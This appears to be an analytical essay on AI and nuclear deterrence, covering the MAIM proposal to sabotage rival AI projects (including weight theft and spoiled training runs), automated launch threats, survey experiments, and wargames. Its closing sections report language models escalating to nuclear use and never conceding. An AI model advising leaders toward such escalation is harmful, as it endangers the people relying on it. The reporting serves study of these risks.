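Russia doesn't fit well with the prediction that states confident in their ability to retaliate will be less interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world and ought to be fairly confident, yet it has shown the most interest in these weapons. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation isn't the only factor. The prediction also becomes impossible to disprove if any risky choice counts as a sign of hidden insecurity.

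The evidence from China is mixed. Chinese researchers doubt that the country's missiles would survive an attack, so the prediction implies that China would take more risks with AI. So far, outsiders have seen China add silos and warheads and test a submarine missile in July 2026. China has also publicly agreed that people should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz himself notes that a state that can afford a larger arsenal may not need to automate. That possibility would be uncomfortable for supporters of disarmament, because a small, vulnerable arsenal might encourage more dangerous uses of AI than a large one.

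Horowitz also thinks the type of government matters. A dictator who fears that officers might refuse an order or turn on the regime could prefer machines. But dictators also dislike giving up control, so it isn't clear which motive would be stronger.

### The worried views and the evidence

Most writing on this subject is pessimistic. In February 2025, Herbert Lin of Stanford used a chatbot to search for works since 2022 on AI and nuclear weapons. He reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that it found several hundred, most of them negative if American military sources and uses in arms control are excluded. A chatbot search is a rough way to survey a field, and agreement among writers who lack data isn't strong evidence. But the pessimists include specialists. Trinkunas and Lin say the contributors to their 2026 collection, which includes Horowitz's article, are "collectively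 pessimistic" about emerging technologies in the short to medium term.

Bracken expects the next 15 years to become "intrinsically more dangerous", whatever policy any one country adopts, because AI will unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces. He is persuasive about the spillover, since better tracking of ships and trucks also helps to find missiles. But he also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy or offset it. If so, countries will keep adapting how they hide their missiles as tracking improves, and no country is likely to gain a lasting ability to disarm a major nuclear power. The danger would come from periods when one side thinks it is ahead.

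Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command as well as conventional systems. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an update of their earlier article, Scharre and Depp say, however, that AI in the Pentagon's nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), NTI agrees that AI is moving into these systems and says the safeguards are not ready. Even if the Pentagon is adopting AI slowly, it may still be doing so faster than it is preparing safeguards. Outsiders know much less about Russia and China.

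The evidence is thin, and Horowitz admits that the data so far hardly support any claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. Nobody outside government knows how well the best tracking systems work, and no nuclear power is known to have fought a war with AI in its early-warning system. The arguments about submarines are the most reliable because they rest on well-understood physics. The arguments about automation bias rest on experiments and accidents outside nuclear forces, and claims about what a frightened leader would do rest mostly on a few Cold War crises.

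Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, argues that the danger is already real. One near miss can prove that something is possible, but not how likely it is. People drew opposite lessons from the near misses of the Cold War. Some concluded that careful planning and alert officers had kept the world safe, and they tend to think good training can make AI manageable too. Others concluded that the world had been lucky, and they expect any added complexity to make the next accident more likely. More evidence may emerge slowly because governments hide such incidents. Petrov's false alarm, for example, did not become public until the 1990s.

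## Deterrence by sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States with advanced AI may have no equivalent of the missile submarine to threaten retaliation with. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think these states can still deter each other by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. They proposed the idea in March 2025, in the paper that compared AI chips to uranium, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks said in an interview that month that he had chosen the name largely to allude to mutual assured destruction, and that the two differed in many ways (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025).

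### Why rivals would attack an AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's superintelligence would threaten every other state. It might kill everybody if the state could not control it, and even a controlled one might invent weapons that left the state's rivals helpless, such as a missile defence good enough that the state no longer feared nuclear retaliation.

The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI carries out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that is a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

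They also argue that large AI projects are easy to find and sabotage. In the interview, Hendrycks said that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He thought one undisclosed flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging app, would let a spy read almost everything happening at the leading American labs. A government could bury its data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, and saboteurs could interfere during excavation.

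Finally, they expect rivals to act on these fears. They point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These are odd examples, because neither attack happened. The Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals, which the United States tolerated.

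### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions, from spying to open conflict. The table pairs each step with a comparable event from Iran's conflict with Israel and the United States.

| Step | Against an AI project | Against Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading a developer's messages and hacking its staff's phones | Israeli agents steal Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran (2018) |
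| Hidden sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | The Stuxnet computer worm damages centrifuges at Natanz (around 2010) |
| Visible sabotage | Deleting code; cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants | An explosion cuts the power at Natanz, and Iran blames Israel (2021) |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites (2025) |
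| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, or threats to targets unrelated to AI | The United States and Israel go to war with Iran (2026) |

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states would rarely need to go beyond sabotage. Training runs often produce poor results without any interference, so a company might never realise that someone had sabotaged one.

According to "Superintelligence Strategy", this standoff is unlikely to stay peaceful unless governments work at it. The paper recommends that they tell each other which actions would bring which response, and improve their cyberweapons so that they don't have to use missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They should also let rivals check that a data centre is only serving ordinary customers, perhaps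 with an AI inspector that gives a verdict without revealing any secrets, and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The paper argues that the standoff would buy time until states could develop more capable AI under rules they could check.

### Stopping a programme instead of punishing an attack

Under mutual assured destruction, a state can own thousands of warheads and faces retaliation only if it fires them, whereas MAIM threatens a state while it is still building its AI. MAIM might also require much more action. Nuclear deterrence works if nobody ever launches a missile, but a government might have to sabotage its rival's AI every year.

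The most systematic comparison is *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It lists seven things that make nuclear deterrence effective. Everyone recognises a nuclear attack as the red line, can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive, and its retaliation succeeds. The weapons don't escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that MAIM lacks four of the seven (the red line, visibility, a known attacker and shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

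In September 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that this list is the wrong standard because MAIM depends on preemption, not retaliation. A state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, so the attacker's identity doesn't matter either.

This is a fair reply, but it makes MAIM a weaker deterrent. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether a rival destroys it or the state gives it up, so the state might as well try to finish it.

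Some invented numbers show how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose a project costs 50 and would be worth 500 on average if nobody interfered. If sabotage stops it with probability m, the expected gain from trying is:

500(1 − m) − 50

This is positive unless m is above 90%. If the rival also inflicted a punishment of 200 whenever it stopped the project, a probability of about 64% would be enough to deter the project. Nuclear retaliation is so severe that it can deter even when it is far from certain.

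Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that continues its project, because the state has to spend money on protecting it. In the illustration, doubling the project's cost to 100 lowers the required probability from 90% to 80%. They add that a state reveals its intentions if it keeps fortifying its project and refuses to negotiate.

A formal model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows what is missing from an AI race. In its version of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than:

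(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here I is the cost of making the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. If I is 10 and D is 100, the prize has to be larger than 22 to justify a strike when π is 90%, and larger than 1,000 when π is 10%. When retaliation is secure, almost no prize is large enough. In the model's race to artificial general intelligence, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. The loser also suffers if the winner's AI goes out of control, so waiting isn't safe either.

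The model covers only the race, but MAIM can be seen as an attempt to add the missing penalty before anyone wins. Both the model and MAIM assume that the winner would dominate, which James Fearon and others doubt.

### Iran as a precedent

Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Similarly, Mueller writes in his paper for Kreps and colleagues that almost all the ways to attack an AI programme, from cyberattacks to assassinations, are ones that states have used or considered against nuclear programmes.

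Iran had already buried its enrichment plant at Fordow under about 80 metres of rock, but in June 2025 American bombers attacked it with the largest conventional bombs they had. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years. But international inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

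So a determined attacker can damage even a buried programme, but may only delay it and then know less about what remains. Similarly, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger programme in secret. AI could be even harder to set back permanently, because a finished model's weights fit on a few drives and its developer can keep copies anywhere. Saboteurs would therefore need to act before training ended.

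Iran, Iraq and Syria, whose reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, also had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, while the United States and China both have them. The closest case between nuclear powers is India's 2025 attack on infrastructure connected to Pakistan's weapons. MAIM resembles a preventive strike more than mutual assured destruction, and its targets would be far more dangerous to attack than any country that has suffered such a strike.

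### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The 2026 war gave the first good evidence of how vulnerable data centres are. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf with swarms of drones the day after the first American and Israeli strikes. More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran also claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles.

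This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are fragile, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would attack one to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Iran was already at war, and Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the United States for giving the centres both military and civilian uses. Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, so they lost much less than Amazon did.

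The attacks have made fortification more attractive. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that the United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues thought high costs would discourage this, but a government may accept those costs after drones have hit its data centres.

American data centres are much harder for China to reach than Abu Dhabi was for Iran. Mazarr writes in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is probably right, but distance is less of an obstacle to delaying a country's biggest training run, because a saboteur may only need to stop one project at a few very large sites. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep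 into Russia to attack its airfields, and a saboteur could attack a power station beside a data centre in the same way.

### Where the red line is

Wildeford and Delaney worry about *salami slicing*, advancing in steps so small that none seems worth a war. If an American company uses slightly more chips and slightly better models each month, China has no obvious moment to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, an intelligence recursion. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written after their reply, accepts that ambiguity can deter. His example is Russia, which is more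 careful because it doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot down one of its jets.

But a country can avoid attacking a power grid by doing nothing, whereas to stay away from an intelligence recursion, its companies would have to give up work they want to do for commercial reasons. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work could go from half to nine-tenths to nearly all without any company deciding to start a recursion. An imprecise line may deter a deliberate dash for superintelligence, but it is much less likely to stop companies from drifting towards a recursion.

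### What a rival can see

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks states will struggle to tell how far their rivals have got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he writes that chips and data centres are visible but can mislead, because progress also depends on new algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's release of R1 surprised them. States could also overestimate a rival. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

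Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that the inspections they propose would reduce it. Arnold objects that the AI inspectors don't exist yet and might not be ready in time.

AI-run research would probably make a project's purpose harder to detect. The lab would not need to gather hundreds of scientists in one place, so rivals could no longer discover the project by noticing that scientists had disappeared. A data center running thousands of AI researchers would also look much the same from above as one answering customers' questions. A rival could find the building by satellite but would need spies or inspectors to learn what was happening inside.

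Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that developers might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off a lot of heat. They are right about the largest projects for now, since the leader will want as many chips as it can get. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so a state might later hide a project that it could not hide today.

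Hendrycks's solution could make dangerous models easier to steal. In the interview, he opposed making American labs secure against Chinese spies, partly because stability improves when each country can see what the other is doing. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. If Chinese intelligence can easily enter a lab, others may be able to as well, and a spy who can watch a project can probably steal from it.

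### Escalation and striking early

An attack on an AI project could start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk such a war.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the race to superintelligence creates this danger, and MAIM reduces it by giving states small steps to take before large ones. This works only while the small steps are effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over racing, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be "dangerously unstable". Developers can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own networks, so progress in AI could make the small steps less effective.

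Starting with small steps, such as hidden cyberattacks, makes an immediate missile strike less likely, but it also encourages attacks on very weak evidence. Suppose leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would do them 100 units of harm and that sabotage would prevent it. If a cyberattack would do them 5 units of harm on average, it is worthwhile once they think there is more than a 5% chance that the rival has begun a recursion. If missile strikes would do them 50 units, that chance must be above 50%. If each cyberattack had a 3% chance of starting an open conflict, ten would have a 26% chance of starting one.

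States also have reasons to sabotage a rival early. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence first might be able to block any later sabotage, so its rival has to act before then. Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side attacking because it expects the other to. He also thinks the time to decide could be short, and David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Months would be long enough to launch a prepared cyberattack, but perhaps not to settle a dispute about the quality of the evidence.

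Hendrycks and Khoja's general defence is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. This defence is convincing if superintelligence would bring sudden domination. The objection that holds up best is that countries preparing to sabotage each other's data centres could create a new danger if superintelligence would not bring such domination, or if leaders don't expect it to.

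### Should data centres be easy or hard to destroy?

Mazarr recommends almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would watch each other closely, keep pace with each other in AI, and protect their data centres by hiding, spreading out and fortifying them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes preventing conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

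Both camps claim to follow the logic of Cold War deterrence. The superpowers made their missiles hard to destroy and, after 1972, left their cities largely undefended. Mazarr treats AI projects like the missiles, reasoning that nobody is tempted to launch a surprise attack on them if it can't destroy them. He complains that MAIM "inverts" this logic by making first strikes a permanent threat. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a project close to superintelligence more like a missile defence, which could free its owner from any fear of retaliation, so rivals would need some way to stop the project.

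Which approach is safer depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to be much better at some tasks than others, so no single project would be worth a war. In that case, protecting projects from attack is sensible. But if a small lead could suddenly become decisive, a state that buried its data centres would appear to be preparing to win, and might provoke the attack it wanted to survive.

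### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps of the argument hold.

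The result is sensitive to the guesses. It would be 39% if each guess were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. His second step also counts only attacks that happen. If fear of sabotage kept the United States from racing at all, MAIM would have worked perfectly, but his calculation would not count that as a success.

So far governments don't seem to think in these terms. Hendrycks said in 2025 that he wasn't claiming China was discussing anything like MAIM. Mazarr writes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Lonergan cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI and deterrence.

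Chinese officials are nevertheless becoming more worried about American AI. In September 2026, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky, 2026, *We're all going to die?*). A government can respond to that fear by repairing its own networks, and would have a reason to sabotage American data centres only if it believed repairs would not be enough.

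## Brinkmanship: automation and the threat of losing control

Brinkmanship relies on a danger that no government fully controls, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a government decides for itself whether to sabotage a rival's data centre. Thomas Schelling developed the theory of brinkmanship around 1960 to explain how a country could use the threat of nuclear war to win a dispute that was plainly not worth fighting one over.

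### A threat that leaves something to chance

Suppose two nuclear powers quarrel over a small territory that is worth 5 to each of them, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If one threatens to start a war unless the other gives way, the other has little reason to believe it, because the country making the threat would lose far more in the war than the territory is worth.

Schelling's solution was to threaten a *chance* of war, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Each step a state takes, such as Kennedy's nuclear alert in 1962, makes it a little more likely that a misunderstanding, a mechanical fault or a frightened officer will start a war that neither government wants.

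A government that gives way loses the stake, S. If it holds out, it faces a probability p of a disaster that would cost it D. It should therefore back down when:

pD > S

If the stake is worth 5 to the rival and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, any risk of disaster above 5% should make the rival yield. A threat to create a 6% risk is easier to believe than a threat of certain war, because a government might accept that risk.

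The state making the threat runs the same risk. If it also values the territory at 5, it should give up at 5% too. If it values the territory at 10, it can tolerate a risk of up to 10%, so a risk between 5% and 10% should make the rival yield first. Brinkmanship therefore favours whichever side cares more, which gives both a reason to exaggerate how much they care. If both sides value the territory at 10 but each wrongly thinks the other will give up at 5%, the risk will rise to 10% before either yields.

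A government that wins a crisis through brinkmanship may come to think it is safe. But if ten independent crises each carry a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since the other driver then knows that only they can still turn. This works only if the other driver sees it happen in time and hasn't thrown out their own wheel as well.

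### Automation as a commitment

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that giving a computer control of a nuclear launch comes closer to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken than anything leaders have tried before. Leaders can already give junior officers the authority to launch, keep missiles on high alert, or make a public threat that would be embarrassing to withdraw. In each case, a person still has to decide to launch and may refuse. A program will carry out its instructions even if the result is suicidal, unless someone has programmed it not to.

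Automation makes punishment more certain if the rival crosses the line, but it also adds a chance that the system will fire by mistake when the rival has done nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of such accidents might help make the rival back down. But this fear can help only if backing down reduces the danger.

Suppose an automated system has a 2% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis if the rival stays out, and an 8% chance of launching if the rival intervenes. Staying out lowers the risk by six percentage points. If the rival values each point at 1, it should give up a stake of 5 to stay out. If the system is less reliable and has a 4% chance of launching by mistake, staying out lowers the risk by only four points, so the rival should intervene even though the system is more dangerous.

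### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system in the 1980s called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a communications link to the Soviet leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

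Perimeter still needed that officer to act, so it was not quite a doomsday machine. It was also defensive, meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. It could not help the Soviet Union seize territory, because an enemy that only defended the territory would not set it off.

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the wider world learned of it only in the 1990s, so it was useless as a public threat. It may have had more effect on Soviet leaders. If they trusted it, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

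A system built for coercion would need a much more sensitive trigger than Perimeter's. Perimeter had to detect a nuclear explosion, which few other events resemble. A system meant to keep NATO out of a war would have to react to missiles or aircraft, and could mistake an exercise for an attack.

A state would also find it difficult to prove that it has such a system. A president could announce that a computer now controls the missiles and secretly keep an off switch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article about their research, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states have good reason to bluff, because a successful bluff brings the benefits without the danger. A state is unlikely to prove its claim by sharing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a country losing a war, or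 from an autocrat known to distrust the armed forces.

However, the rival doesn't need to be certain that the system is real. If it sees only a 10% chance of that, and a real system would certainly fire, intervening carries a 10% risk. That is twice the 5% risk at which a state with a stake of 5 should back down.

### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument on people in Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads a NATO force in Estonia. They asked the participants to imagine that it is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended five years ago, and Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

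In one version of the scenario, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on.

The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second survey, they removed the statements that a computer or Putin would make the final decision, because these might have exaggerated the difference between the versions. Each member of the public read one randomly assigned version. In October 2024 the researchers surveyed 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order because the sample was small.

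| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Support for intervening about 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

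In the 2023 survey, 20% of the public strongly opposed intervening against an automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. But 42–47% still supported intervening, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to NATO's promise to defend Estonia and to some people's suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is somewhat inconsistent. The researchers had expected people to back down *because* they found the automated threat more believable. The public in 2024 found it more believable but was not clearly more willing to back down, while the MPs were more willing to back down although they did not find it more believable.

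Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible reasons for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the automated threat was unprecedented. The backing-down condition alone cannot explain the first reason, because it uses only the best estimate of the risk. A government that follows the condition should treat a firm estimate of 39% the same as a very shaky one.

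The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% on average, whichever version they read. At that risk, intervening makes sense under the condition only if protecting Estonia and the alliance matters more than 39% as much as avoiding a nuclear attack. Some MPs may value them that highly, and those who favoured intervening may have put the risk much lower than the average. But people answering a survey may not weigh the risk against what is at stake at all.

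The researchers expected automated threats to work against Russia by making the British public more afraid of it and more supportive of military spending. The 2023 survey found no significant effect of this kind, perhaps because people already felt so threatened by Russia that automation could make little difference.

### What a survey can show about leaders

No country is known to have made a nuclear threat of this kind, so researchers have no historical record to study. Experiments are useful because two randomly chosen groups read almost the same story, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the automation. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which political elites and the public generally responded the same way.

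But most MPs will never decide whether to fight a nuclear power. A prime minister in a real crisis would argue with advisers and allies for days, receive private messages from Moscow, and be responsible for the result. They would also have to judge whether the automated system was real, whereas the survey told people that it was.

The experiments also test only the people receiving the threat, so they can't show whether Putin or any other leader would give up control to make it. An automated system would endanger the leader's own country for as long as it was on. If it had a 1% chance each month of starting a war by mistake, it would have about an 11% chance of doing so within a year.

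The history of ordinary nuclear threats gives another reason for caution. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that such threats work for anything except self-defence. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would stop India from driving them out. India fought anyway, and Pakistan withdrew.

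The experiments give some reason to think that automation could make a nuclear threat more effective, but the effect is modest and might disappear in a real crisis. Some of the danger would remain even if automation didn't make threats more effective, because a leader who is losing a war might try it when nothing else has worked.

### A wargame with human players

Wargames put people under more pressure than surveys do, because opponents respond to their decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and Japan all had many autonomous systems.

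The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the game's moves that year. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, but China only watched. RAND says players used such settings to signal their resolve, but in this case the signal did not stop China from challenging them.

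China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans didn't understand the purpose, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died yet, and the Chinese players may have thought that destroying machines carried little risk. But the United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

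RAND blamed some of the escalation on how each side divided decisions and risk between people and machines. China left many decisions to machines while its own people were at risk. Its opponents left most decisions to people and put machines at risk, which made escalation less likely but let China control the pace.

RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems to matter at least as much as speed. The American players didn't know what the one-ship blockade meant, and China misjudged how they would react to the loss of uncrewed aircraft.

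Different players might have stopped after the first aircraft, as the United States did in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared a strike in response but called it off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also let AI models play the leaders. A model that tends to recommend escalation could influence the officers it advises.

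An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now outdated: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten games for each model in each of three scenarios, or 150 in all.

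GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.1–0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base. Countries took hundreds of actions in a game, so even a tiny share could mean a nuclear war. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks were 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per game.

All five models also built up their armed forces, although disarmament was among the options. Some games escalated suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted it. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack by writing that many countries had nuclear weapons, and added, "We have it! Let's use it."

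In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in a game much closer to brinkmanship. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both players moved at the same time.

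When a player chose a nuclear action, Payne's game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent did not. Such accidents happened in 86% of games.

In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

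| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases by turning lesser actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. This fits Schelling's theory, which implies that a player trying to stop just short of disaster can still cause one.

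After any nuclear action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Their most peaceful action was to return to where the crisis had started.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem much more cautious than it was. Payne acknowledges that no scenario was played both with and without a deadline, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

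### Why these games do not forecast what states will do

In Payne's game, the player that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model facing defeat on the last turn could try to win with a nuclear strike. In the backing-down condition, these rules make the disaster hardly worse than losing the stake, so a player almost never has a reason to yield. A real leader who starts a nuclear war, however, may lose their family and their country.

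*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that Payne's game rewarded aggression and several times forced the players into more aggressive moves.

The design of the game may matter a great deal. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected similar escalation when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, but the players found ways to avoid war (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026). The players avoided war again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

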